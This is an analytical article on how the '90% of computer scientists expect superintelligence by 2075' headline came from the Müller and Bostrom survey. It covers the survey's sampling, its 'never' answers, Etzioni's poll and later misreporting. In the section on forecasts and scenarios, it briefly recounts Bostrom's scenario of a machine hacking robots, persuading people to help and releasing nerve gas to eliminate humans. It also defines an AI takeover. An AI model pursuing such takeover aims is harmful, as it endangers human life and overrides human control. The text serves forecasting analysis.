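# Forecasts that machines will surpass human intelligence by 2075: where they come from and why they are hard to check

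## What does a forecast like "human-level AI by 2075" say?

Newspapers, survey researchers and AI companies regularly publish dates for the arrival of machines that match or surpass human intelligence. These are dated forecasts, which claim that a stated event will happen by a stated year. One example is a short Big Think web article, *Machines Will Outsmart Humans by 2075, Say 90% of Computer Scientists*. Its date comes from a 2012 and 2013 survey that the philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*.

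Before anyone can sensibly agree or disagree with a dated forecast, it needs six parts:

1. An event: what is supposed to happen.
2. A threshold: how much of it has to happen before it counts.
3. A year.
4. A probability that the event comes by that year.
5. A holder: the person or group whose opinion this is.
6. Conditions: what has to stay true of the world for the forecast to apply at all.

Big Think's headline clearly states two of the six parts, the year (2075) and who holds the view (computer scientists). It only partly specifies the event. Machines will "outsmart" humans, but the headline gives no threshold for what counts. A chess program already outsmarts every human at chess, and nobody would count that. The text under the headline calls the event superintelligence but doesn't define that either. There are no conditions and no probability. The 90% in the headline looks like a probability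 but is a share of people.

Shares of people and probabilities come apart easily. Take a hundred computer scientists. If ninety of them each put the chance of the event by 2075 at 55%, it is true that 90% of them expect it, and yet those ninety are barely leaning towards yes. If all hundred put the chance at 90%, the group is close to sure. (How the survey's own 90%, which was a probability, turned into a head count is a story for a later section.)

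The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a forecast that specifies its event, threshold, year, probability and holder. It draws on a standing panel of AI experts and of generalists with strong forecasting records. The median expert, whose answer is in the middle when the answers are put in order, gives an 80% probability that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The threshold is a system on commercial sale that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human. A second answer is conditional. If the event happens before 2100, the median expert's date for it is 2050.

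Letting a vote of panelists determine whether the event has happened makes it clear who decides, but the forecast is easy to misreport. On another question, the institute asked experts what share of the panel would one day describe AI progress as "rapid". It first published the answer as if it were the probability of rapid progress. A comment under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* records that, after criticism, the institute went back to the original wording, which was that the average expert thought 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario.

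The forecast "AGI 2027" is at the other extreme. It is the last of nine predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. The prediction comes with no definition of AGI, so the blogger Lee (2026) asked in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* how anyone could grade it a year later.

### Four different events

Much of the missing threshold hides in the name of the event. Four names recur, and they stand for different things.

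**High-level machine intelligence (HLMI)** is Müller and Bostrom's term for a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". They coined it because words like "singularity" would have tied the questionnaire to a particular camp. Machines would qualify if they could keep accounts, drive lorries, nurse patients and do most other jobs about as well as the ordinary worker in each job, even if the best surgeons and mathematicians were still well ahead. The definition is ambiguous. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they might have specified whether "most" meant most professions or the professions in which most people work, and one expert replied that they could not tell what a typical human is.

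Later surveys kept the abbreviation HLMI but changed its definition. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the H stands for "human-level", and machines must do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, HLMI arrives only when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so the definition would be met once such machines were possible, even if nobody used them.

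The forecast date can depend heavily on wording like this, even when two events sound nearly identical. In the newest round of the same survey series, which researchers answered in December 2024, the aggregate forecast was a 50% chance of machines that do every *task* by 2042, and of machines that can take over every *occupation* by 2098. The researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

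**Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** is a looser term, for AI that matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks. "Cognitive" matters here. A system that could do every desk job in the world and could not wire a house would be AGI by the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, and would fall short of HLMI as Grace and colleagues define it. The distance between the two would then depend on robotics. (Their respondents, in 2023, thought it would take 17 years before a machine had even odds of being able to install the wiring in a new home.)

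The term is loose enough that some researchers think AGI has already arrived. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 of them. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said AGI exists, defined as the ability to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person, while only 5.9% said superintelligence does. A poll that small is weak evidence about the field, but the respondents clearly treated AGI and superintelligence as separate events.

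**Superintelligence** is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A machine at the HLMI level does the work of an ordinary chemist. A superintelligence would outperform the best living chemist by as much as chess programs outperform grandmasters, and would have a similar lead in nearly every other field.

Forecasters who date both human-level AI and AI that far surpasses humans usually leave a gap between the two. In Live Science's *Intelligent Robots Will Overtake Humans by 2100, Experts Say*, the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicts computers as smart as humans by 2029 and billions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence by 2045. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that HLMI exists and estimate how soon machines would then greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two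 years and a 75% chance within thirty, leaving a 25% chance that it would take longer or never happen.

The main question is whether machines that can do AI research would speed that research up a lot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that experts disagree, and cites a pilot study on whether AI could soon progress as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave that a median probability of 20%, and skilled generalist forecasters gave it 8%.

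**An AI takeover** is a situation in which AI systems, rather than people, hold decisive power over the world. HLMI, AGI and superintelligence are levels of ability, and ability alone does not determine who is in charge. A superintelligent system could spend forty years designing drugs in a data centre that its owners can switch off, without any takeover. A takeover could also happen without superintelligence, if governments and firms handed their armies and budgets to systems no cleverer than the staff they replaced.

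Surveyors ask about loss of power in a separate question. In the survey round that Portfolio describes, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI leads to human extinction or to a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power. The question named no year, so the answer gives no date for a takeover. The question also combined extinction with loss of power, which are different outcomes.

### A probability spread over years

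Someone who has thought about human-level machine intelligence probably has a range of years in mind. Suppose a forecaster gives it a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2090. These figures are cumulative, so the 50% includes the 10%. She puts 10% on the years up to 2030, 40% on 2031 to 2050, 40% on 2051 to 2090, and 10% on later or never. She therefore gives each year in the 2040s a probability of about 2%, and each year in the 2070s about 1%.

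The three dates are her 10%, 50% and 90% years. Let F(t) be the probability she gives to HLMI existing by the end of year t. Then F(2030) = 0.1, F(2050) = 0.5 and F(2090) = 0.9. Her 90% year is the first year in which F reaches 0.9.

A newspaper could report that this woman predicts HLMI by 2030, by 2050 or by 2090, and it would be quoting her figures correctly each time. The 90% year is the easiest of the three to misread. She is nearly sure that HLMI will exist by 2090, but she thinks it as likely as not that it will exist by 2050, forty years earlier.

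Survey researchers build curves from three such points. Grace and colleagues took three pairs of year and probability from each respondent, fitted a gamma distribution (a standard smooth curve for waiting times) to them, and averaged the curves. Both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, so any published curve partly reflects the analyst's choices.

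The dates also depend on what respondents are told to assume. Müller and Bostrom told theirs to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Without that instruction, someone who fears a world war in the 2040s would presumably have given later years.

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, assuming that AGI comes before 2100. The median expert gives that assumption an 80% chance of being true. Multiplying each figure by 0.8 removes the assumption and gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These results are approximate because the medians of a group don't multiply as exactly as one person's probabilities do. Without the assumption, the panel's forecast reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

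### Median and mean

A group forecast combines several people's answers into a single year. Suppose five people give human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035, 2040, 2050, 2060 and 2070, respectively. The median, or middle answer, is 2050. The mean, which is the sum divided by five, is 2051. The two are so close here that it makes no practical difference which one is reported.

Suppose the fifth person changes her answer from 2070 to 3000. The median stays at 2050 because her answer is still later than that. The mean jumps to 2237, more than 170 years after any date the other four gave. If she answers "never", the median is still 2050, but the mean can't be calculated because "never" is not a number.

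Forecasts of future technology are lopsided in just this way. Nobody can sensibly name a year that has already passed, while the future has no end. Müller and Bostrom's form accepted any year up to 5000, and the pull on the mean is plain in their results:

| | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10% year | 2022 | 2036 |
| 50% year | 2040 | 2081 |
| 90% year | 2075 | 2183 |

Both columns leave out the "never" answers. For the 90% question, 28 people (16.5%) answered "never", and treating those answers as very late years would presumably have moved the median later too. The 2075 in the headline is the median year by which respondents who named a year thought HLMI would be 90% likely. About half of them gave a later year.

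### Forecasts, scenarios and goals

A scenario is one story told in detail. Big Think's item includes one a few lines below the dates, quoting Bostrom on how a machine might eliminate humans. It might hack into robots and automated laboratories, or persuade people to help, then spread microscopic self-copying devices around the world and have them produce nerve gas at a set time. The scenario has no year or probability, and Bostrom uses "might" throughout. A reader who has just read "by 2075" could easily assume the date applies to the scenario too.

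Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, classify scenarios as conditional predictions, in which certain outcomes follow if certain conditions hold. One of their examples is that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were easy to copy and cheap to run. Someone can accept this without having an opinion on whether or when such AI will exist. Each added detail also makes a scenario less likely to happen in full. If a scenario has five steps, each 80% likely given the steps before it, the chance that all five happen is about 33% (0.8⁵).

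A goal is also different from a forecast. The textbook chapter *1.2 Forecasting, planning and goals* (OTexts) defines forecasting as predicting the future as accurately as possible with all the information available, and goals as "what you would like to have happen". Suppose a company announces that it will build human-level AI by 2030. The announcement can be sincere even if the managers privately put the chance at 30%, because ambitious targets are a normal way to run a laboratory and can help raise money. It is still some evidence about the date, since the company knows its own budget and plans, and trying to build something makes success more likely. But the announcement isn't a forecast until the company gives a probability and defines what it intends to build.

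## Where does the year 2075 come from?

The year 2075 is the median answer to one question on a short web form. Müller and Bostrom, then both at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, sent the form to about 550 people between November 2012 and the spring of 2013 and got 170 answers. At the time, some people worried that very capable machines might arrive within decades, while others dismissed the idea as science fiction. Earlier polls on the question had been small. Müller and Bostrom planned to use the results in a paper and in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), and they mentioned the book in the invitation.

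### The four groups

Müller and Bostrom didn't draw a random sample of AI researchers. They wrote to four ready-made groups.

PT-AI was the audience of the conference "Philosophy and Theory of AI", which Müller organised in Thessaloniki in October 2011. The 88 participants got the form more than a year later. Most were theorists who did no technical work, and many distrusted claims that AI would progress easily. About 15 had come for a workshop on philosophy and the web, and several of them didn't reply.

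The AGI group consisted of 111 people at two linked conferences in Oxford in December 2012, one on artificial general intelligence and the other on its impacts and risks. Müller and Bostrom organised the conference on impacts and hosted the other. They announced the poll at the meeting and sent the form about ten days later. The great majority of the group did technical work, and the group believed strongly that AI research should return to building general intelligence, which only a small minority of the field was trying to do in 2012.

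EETN is the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers and had about 250 members. Müller and Bostrom couldn't get the members' individual addresses, so in April 2013 they sent the request to the association's mailing list.

The TOP100 group was the 100 most-cited authors in AI, according to Microsoft Academic Search in May 2013. Müller and Bostrom removed authors who had died, added others to bring the total back to 100, and searched the web for their email addresses. These researchers were older than the average academic, and many worked in the United States.

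Everyone got up to two reminders, ten days apart. The response rate was 65% in the AGI group, 49% in PT-AI, 29% in TOP100 and 10% in EETN, or 31% overall. Müller and Bostrom attribute the differences partly to the fact that people in PT-AI and AGI knew who was writing to them. As a result, 115 of the 170 answers (68%) came from people who had attended a conference that one or both of them had run. A few people belonged to more than one group. They got one form, but Müller and Bostrom counted their answer once for each group, so the 170 answers may come from slightly fewer than 170 people.

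According to the letter sent to the TOP100, the questionnaire would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion", but just 29 of the 100 replied.

Of the 170 respondents, 107 gave computer science as their main discipline, 20 philosophy and 14 psychology or cognitive science. They rated their own expertise on the questions at 5.85 on average, on a scale from 0 (none) to 9 (expert).

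### The question and the answers

The questionnaire first defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that matches a typical human in most professions. Müller and Bostrom then asked which research approaches might contribute most to building one, so that people would think about what the work involves before estimating a date. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%, and artificial neural networks, the technique behind today's leading systems, got 39.6%. The approaches people chose had no noticeable connection with the dates they later gave.

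For the question on dates, respondents were to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". By what year, Müller and Bostrom asked, would they see a 10%, a 50% and a 90% "probability for such HLMI to exist"? For each of the three, people picked a year from a menu that ran from 2012 to 5000, or ticked a box marked "never". (Two more questions, on superintelligence and on the long-run impact on humanity, didn't affect the dates.)

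This table has the median answers, with the means in brackets:

| Group | Answers | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 (2043) | 2048 (2092) | 2080 (2247) |
| AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 (2033) | 2040 (2073) | 2065 (2130) |
| EETN | 26 of 250 | 2020 (2033) | 2050 (2097) | 2093 (2292) |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 | 2024 (2034) | 2050 (2072) | 2070 (2168) |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 (2036) | 2040 (2081) | 2075 (2183) |

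None of the four groups had a median of 2075 for the 90% year. The AGI group's median was 2065 and the Greek researchers' was 2093, so the pooled figure depends on how many people answered from each group. The AGI group supplied 42% of the answers, which seems to have had a large effect on the 50% year. The pooled median for that year was 2040, the same as the AGI group's, while the other three groups' medians were 2048 or 2050.

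The 90% year is more robust. Averaging the four group medians, so that each group counts equally, gives 2047 for the 50% year and 2077 for the 90% year. This check is crude, but it suggests that a different mix of the same four groups would also have produced a 90% year near 2075.

Individual respondents differed much more than the groups did. The standard deviation of the 90% years, a measure of how widely answers scatter around their mean, was 396 years. PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* collects remarks that some respondents left on the form. Hiroshi Yamakawa of Fujitsu Laboratories expected high-level machine intelligence between 2017 and 2025. Marios Daoutis took the "foreseeable future" to mean the next 50 to 100 years. Roman Yampolskiy wrote that it could happen in 20 years or in 500, and that the date was irrelevant compared with the impact. Rolf Pfeifer found it extremely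 hard to offer anything "beyond mere guessing".

AI Impacts, a group that collects AI forecasts, gives different medians for the most-cited researchers (TOP100) than the paper does. Its page *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* lists 2022, 2040 and 2075, in a table credited to Bostrom's book. The paper and the results page on the PT-AI conference site both list 2024, 2050 and 2070. AI Impacts' TOP100 row is identical to the row for all respondents combined. The same table gives PT-AI's response rate as 43%, but 43 is the number of people who replied, and the rate was 49%. Both look like copying errors, and AI Impacts' overview list, *AI Timeline Surveys*, repeats the TOP100 row.

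The slip matters because the TOP100 answers are arguably the best part of the survey. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project in 2016, found that most surveys had polled groups that were mainly not AI scientists, were mainly enthusiasts for human-level AI, or were not chosen by an objective rule. He considered the TOP100 poll the only one that avoided all three faults. The 50% year given by these researchers, the most eminent in the field, was ten years later than that of the pool, which was dominated by conference-goers, and their 90% year was five years earlier. A reader who relies on the mistaken row would think the two groups gave the same years.

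### The people who ticked "never"

The medians and means leave out everyone who ticked "never". This hardly matters for the 10% and 50% years, where two and seven people ticked it, but it removes 28 people, about one in six, for the 90% year.

People who ticked "never" for the 90% year may still have expected machines to reach the human level, without being 90% sure of it by any date. Someone who thinks the chance will climb to 70% over the centuries and then stay there should name a year for 50% and tick "never" for 90%. At least 21 of the 28 who ticked "never" for 90% apparently reasoned along these lines, since only seven people ticked "never" for 50%.

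If the other 142 respondents all named a year, then half of them, 71 people, gave 2075 or earlier. That is 42% of all 170 respondents, counting the 28 who were left out. So most respondents were probably not 90% confident of high-level machine intelligence by 2075, even though 2075 is the survey's median year for that level of confidence.

Two details could shift the 42%. Several people may have answered exactly 2075, which would raise the count slightly above 71. Others may have left the question blank, which would lower the count because fewer than 142 people would have named a year. Another result hints that some did. On the question about research approaches, 17.8% of respondents (about 30 people) ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", yet only two ticked "never" for a 10% chance. The rest must either have named a year despite having just said that no method would help,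 or have left the question blank. If 20 people left it blank, the count would be 61, or about 41% of the 150 who answered.

If the 28 "never" answers counted as later than any year, the median would fall between the 85th and 86th of all 170 answers. That is about 60% of the way through the 142 answers that named a year, instead of halfway.

Finding the exact year requires the individual answers, but the published summaries allow an estimate. Measured in years after 2012, the answers have a median of 63 and a mean of 171. If they follow a lognormal curve, a standard lopsided shape with a long tail of late values, the median and mean determine the whole curve. On that curve, 60% of the answers fall by about 91 years after 2012, just past 2100. The curve also implies a standard deviation of roughly 430 years, reasonably close to the 396 in the paper, so the assumed shape isn't wildly wrong.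 The estimate could still be ten or fifteen years off, especially because people like round numbers. The same calculation moves the 50% year only from 2040 to about 2042.

Leaving out the "never" answers therefore probably made the 2075 date about 25 years earlier than it would have been. Müller and Bostrom had a defensible reason to leave them out of the mean, which can't be calculated with a "never" in it. But a median can include those answers, and a median for all 170 people would have described the group better.

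### The people who didn't reply

Another 379 people did not return the questionnaire. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had argued since the 1960s that AI research rested on mistaken ideas about the mind, was in the PT-AI group because he was a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference. He refused to take part, writing, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," in a reply that Müller and Bostrom printed with his permission. He considered any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided, given what he called the failure of all work in AI, and thought even drawing up the questions was a waste of time.

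If many sceptics reacted as Dreyfus did, the survey would have missed the people most likely to give late dates or tick "never". Some who did reply had similar complaints. Tom Ziemke remarked that most of the questionnaire made sense only to people who believed that such machines were possible. J. Mark Bishop suspected "an over-optimistic bias" in the sample. He also said he had felt forced to answer "never" because he could not record on the form his view that a machine might match humans in several narrow professions without any machine managing most professions at once.

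Suppose again that 71 respondents were at least 90% confident by 2075. The proportion among everyone invited would be 13% if none of the 379 people who did not respond shared that confidence, and 82% if all of them did. Neither extreme is believable, but we can't tell from the survey alone where between them the true proportion lies.

Müller and Bostrom tried to measure non-response bias. They picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and pressed them by personal email to answer, explaining that this would help to detect bias. Three replied. Müller and Bostrom left out the AGI group because it "appears already biased in the opposite direction", and EETN because they couldn't tell which of its members had already responded.

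The one extra answer from PT-AI was later than that group's median by 55 years for the 50% year and 169 years for the 90% year. The two extra answers from TOP100, a group of the world's most-cited AI researchers, were far earlier than their group's median. Based on the differences in the paper, their combined answers were about 2015 for the 10% year, 2025 for the 50% year and 2030 for the 90% year. These two researchers had not responded at first, and their forecasts would have been among the earliest in the survey.

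From this, Müller and Bostrom concluded that they had "found no support" for the worry that non-respondents would have given later dates, though they admitted that the sample was too small for confident judgement. Their conclusion is fair, but two early answers and one very late one can't show that non-respondents would not have given later dates, and 25 of the 28 people did not answer even when pressed. The follow-up therefore leaves Dreyfus's objection about as strong as it was before.

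Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected to the choice of people invited. He pointed out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts by the citation ranking, while 72 came from a conference for people trying to build general intelligence, who might be predisposed to expect it early. The group medians support his objection for the 50% year, but for the 90% year the leading experts' median was five years earlier than the whole pool's.

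Walsh put the same question to 200 authors from two mainstream AI conferences in early 2017, and their median 90% year was 2109. Much of the 34-year difference may come from how the two surveys treated "never" answers, and not only from a less enthusiastic sample. Walsh offered "after 2100" and "never" alongside a short list of years, and he read his medians off the cumulative answers, which presumably kept the "never" votes in. The 2012–13 median left out that survey's "never" answers, and restoring them moves it to somewhere around 2100.

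### Etzioni's poll

The best-known challenge to Bostrom's figures came from Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, who suspected that they didn't represent the views of the field. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers it has honoured for a long record of important work. Eighty replied, including Geoffrey Hinton, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig.

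Etzioni asked when "we will achieve Superintelligence", using Bostrom's description of it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none of the 80 respondents chose the next 10 years, 6 (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose never. Etzioni published the result in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016, under a headline stating that the experts didn't think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

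Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered Etzioni in the same magazine. Dafoe was also a research associate at the institute that Bostrom directed, and Russell had filled in both surveys. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, they first objected that Etzioni had asked only about timing, not about a threat. He had then treated anything more than 25 years off as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and so no cause for concern. Russell had himself chosen "more than 25 years", and he was worried. They added that, by the same logic, people could ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

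Dafoe and Russell also objected that Etzioni's results agreed with Bostrom's. In Bostrom's earlier survey, more than half of the most-cited researchers (the TOP100) thought human-level machines would take more than 25 years to become even 50% likely. Anyone who thinks that should also expect superintelligence, which is much harder, to take more than 25 years, as 67.5% of the Fellows in Etzioni's survey did. The arithmetic is right, since the TOP100's median year for a 50% chance was 2050, about 37 years after they answered. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, a longer comparison that Dafoe and Russell published with their article also found the two surveys similar.

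That consistency means little, though, because Etzioni's categories were so broad. His third option, "more than 25 years", started in 2041 and had no end, so a Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 and one who expected it in 2900 would have given the same answer. Etzioni also didn't ask for probabilities, so we can't tell whether a Fellow who chose that option was nearly certain or just leaning that way. Walsh thought the two sets of answers looked similar if one equates Etzioni's question with the 90% year, but he found the question too ambiguous and the options too coarse to conclude much. Etzioni's poll gives no good reason to reject 2075 and no real support for it. It does show that a quarter of a distinguished group answered "never" to superintelligence when given that option.

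Etzioni replied on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and said that differences remained over the details.

### What Müller and Bostrom claimed for it

Bostrom had less faith in the dates than many of the people who later quoted them. Dafoe and Russell cite his view that the survey medians "do not have enough probability mass on later arrival dates", meaning that his respondents were too confident of an early arrival. In another passage of his book, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Superintelligence reading group 2 forecasting AI*, he warns that "one should not read too much into these expert surveys" because of small samples, selection biases and, above all, the unreliability of the opinions themselves. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, an interview from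 the same year as the book, Bostrom (2014) answered "Nobody knows" when asked how long we have until a machine becomes superintelligent. He advised thinking of probability spread over a wide range of dates instead of a particular year.

In their paper, Müller and Bostrom thought it fair to say, with some reservations, that experts considered machines very likely to reach overall human ability by 2075. But they also stressed that their aim was to "gauge the perception", not to get well-founded predictions.

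## How did the survey become a headline?

A *Financial Times* review published ten days after Bostrom's book came out turned the survey's 90% from a probability into a share of people. Big Think's summary of the review then changed nearly every other detail.

In their abstract, Müller and Bostrom were careful to present the results as chances. They gave the "median estimate of respondents" as a one in two chance of HLMI around 2040 to 2050, "rising to a nine in ten chance by 2075". But the abstract doesn't define HLMI, and it mentions neither the condition that science continues undisturbed nor the people who ticked "never". Their closing summary was looser still. It refers to "overall human ability", which sounds like more than most professions, and they concluded that "the experts think that superintelligence is likely to come in a few decades".

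Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out on 3 July 2014, according to Goodreads. He attached a probability to each of the three median dates, according to the summary in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion of the book. It also quotes his doubt about the last date, since a 10% probability of no HLMI by 2075 "or even 2100" seemed too low to him.

### The review and the summary of the review

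Clive Cookson reviewed the book for the *Financial Times* on 13 July 2014. In an excerpt that the blog Afflictor reprinted, he wrote that about half the world's AI specialists expected human-level machine intelligence by 2040, "according to recent surveys", and that "90 per cent say it will arrive by 2075".

The central error is in the second half of that sentence, where Cookson treats the 90% as a share of specialists rather than a probability. He also overstates their certainty. Someone who gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2075 allowed a one in ten chance that it would not come by then, but Cookson has the specialists saying that it will. He also presents 170 respondents, most of whom had attended a conference that Müller or Bostrom ran, as the specialists of the whole world.

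Cookson was accurate on other points. He wrote that "we are still far from real AI", that Bostrom was cautious about the timing, and that superintelligence would be a later step. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute publicised the review, quoting its praise for his arguments and directing readers to the original.

The Big Think item is a short summary with a link to the *Financial Times*. Its writer reported that half of the "computer programmers surveyed by the Financial Times" expected machines to outsmart humans by 2040, and that "a stunning 90 percent" expected superintelligence by 2075. The newspaper hadn't surveyed anyone. Cookson mentions "recent surveys" without saying who ran them, which probably explains the mistake. Because of it, a reader who wants to check the figure will look for a poll that doesn't exist.

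| | Who holds the view | What happens by 2075 | What the 90% measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | The median respondent among those who named a year | Machines can do most professions as well as a typical human | Probability |
| Cookson's review | AI specialists worldwide | Human-level machine intelligence | People |
| Big Think, text | Computer programmers | Superintelligence | People |
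| Big Think, headline | Computer scientists | Machines outsmart humans | People |

Replacing HLMI with superintelligence is also a serious change. The median respondent gave superintelligence a 75% chance of arriving within thirty years of HLMI. Someone who held both median views would therefore give superintelligence by 2105 a chance of at least 0.9 × 0.75, or roughly 68%. Big Think's figure was 90% by 2075, and it referred to a share of people rather than a probability.

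### Five invented respondents

It's easy to build a group whose median 90% year is 2075 although far fewer than 90% of its members are confident of that date. Here are five invented people, with the years by which they give HLMI a 50% and a 90% chance, and the chance they give it by 2075:

| | 50% year | 90% year | Chance by 2075 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2030 | 2045 | 97% |
| Ben | 2035 | 2060 | 94% |
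| Chloe | 2040 | 2075 | 90% |
| David | 2055 | 2120 | 70% |
| Emma | 2100 | 2200 | 40% |

Chloe is in the middle of both columns of years, so the medians are 2040 and 2075, as in the real survey. But only three of the five people (60%), Ana, Ben and Chloe, are at least 90% sure of HLMI by 2075. David thinks HLMI is fairly likely by then, and Emma thinks it probably won't exist yet.

Suppose Farid and Hana join the group and tick "never" for the 90% year. If the organisers leave "never" answers out of the median, as Müller and Bostrom did, the median is still 2075. But the share of people whose 90% year is 2075 or earlier falls to three in seven, or 43%, which happens to be close to the 42% estimated for the real survey.

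Of the respondents who named a year, about half gave HLMI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, about half gave it at least a 50% chance by 2040, and about half gave it at least a 90% chance by 2075.

The error is easy to miss because Cookson's figure for 2040 is about right. Half of the respondents did think there was at least a 50% chance of HLMI by then. Since the probability and the share of respondents are both 50%, confusing them doesn't change the figure.

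The survey's numbers rule out the strict reading of the 2075 figure. If 90% of the respondents had been 90% sure of a date no later than 2075, then 153 of the 170 would have named that year or an earlier one. But 28 ticked "never", so at most 142 named any year.

Perhaps Cookson only meant that 90% of researchers thought HLMI more likely than not by 2075. That claim is easier to satisfy, and the published figures allow a rough check. If the years respondents gave for a 50% chance of HLMI follow a lognormal curve, the same lopsided shape used earlier to estimate the effect of the "never" answers, then about 70% of all respondents thought HLMI at least as likely as not by 2075. The shape of the curve is a guess, and the true share could be five or ten points higher or lower. Either way it would be a large majority, but probably still less than 90%.

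What the survey does license is something like this: in 2012 and 2013, about four in ten of 170 respondents from four hand-picked groups were at least 90% sure that machines would be able to do most human professions by 2075, provided that science continued without major disruption. That is too long for a headline. But "Typical surveyed expert is 90% sure machines will match humans by 2075" has twelve words, one more than Big Think's headline, and it is much closer to the result. (It still leaves out the condition and the "never" answers.)

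### Other reviewers made the same mistake

In *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, a review of Bostrom's book in the December 2014 issue of the American magazine Reason, Ronald Bailey also turned the probabilities into shares of people. He wrote that about 10% of AI researchers expected the first machine with human-level intelligence in the next ten years, 50% expected it by the middle of the century, and "nearly all" expected it by the century's end.

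Chace reported in *Book review superintelligence* that 50% of 160 leading researchers expected artificial general intelligence by 2050 and 90% by 2100. Neither Bailey nor Chace used Cookson's years, so they probably didn't copy him. The later end date, 2100, may come from Bostrom's remark about 2075 "or even 2100". At least two readers of the book seem to have made the same mistake separately, which suggests that results presented this way are easy to misread.

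Readers on the forum LessWrong argued about Bailey's 10% in *[Link] Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*. One called it a misunderstanding, saying that 50% of researchers had actually given HLMI a 10% probability by 2022. Another thought the same at first, then looked at a graph in the survey paper that plots, year by year, the proportion of experts who had reached 10%, 50% and 90% confidence.

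As this reader understood the graph, one in ten experts gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by about 2020, and one in ten gave it a 90% chance by about 2030. So maybe one in ten was 70% sure it would arrive by about 2025, which is roughly what Bailey had written. Another comment suggested that Bailey had probably got "the right number by accident", and the last reply conceded, "Gosh, you might be right!"

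Both readers have a point. The first was explaining where Bailey's number came from, and the second was checking whether the sentence was true anyway. The reasoning from the graph is sound. A person's 70% year has to lie between their 50% year and their 90% year, so if the graph readings are right, the 70% years of the most optimistic tenth of the experts fall between 2020 and 2030. Whether 70% confidence counts as "believing" it will happen is a matter of taste.

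The rest of Bailey's passage isn't accurate, even by luck, because "nearly all" overstates the share of respondents who expected HLMI by 2100. By the estimate that put the "never" answers back in, only about half were 90% sure of HLMI by then, and around four in five thought it more likely than not.

### Retellings with and without the probability

Some journalists and bloggers got the main point right. Metro ran a Bloomberg article that put "the probability of a machine reaching human-level intelligence" at 10% by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. It also gave the number of respondents and quoted the definition of HLMI in full. NZ Herald printed a version of the same text, also with the definition.

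Even so, a phrase like "the probability was 90 percent" makes the middle opinion of a divided group sound like a measurement. The Bloomberg article also exaggerates towards the end, where it describes the field's brightest minds as "predicting the end of human intellectual supremacy by midcentury". The median respondent gave only even odds by 2040, and those odds were for machines that match ordinary workers, not the brightest minds.

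The blog Wait But Why came closest to explaining the statistics. Its passage on the survey, as reprinted in Ogilvy's *Future of Work, Think Series*, includes the question with its condition about scientific activity. It correctly describes the median participant as someone who thinks artificial general intelligence is more likely than not within 25 years. However, the blog called the 10% year "optimistic" and the 90% year "pessimistic". Müller and Bostrom hadn't used those words in the question, and not everyone would consider an early arrival the optimistic case.

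The blogger also makes a subtler mistake in telling teenagers that the median respondent, "along with over half of the group of AI experts", is almost certain that AGI will happen within their lifetime. That would follow if everyone had named a year, but when the "never" answers are included, half of the group reaches 90% confidence only around 2100. The passage describes 2040 as 25 years away, so it dates from about 2015, and a reader who was fifteen then would be about 100 in 2100.

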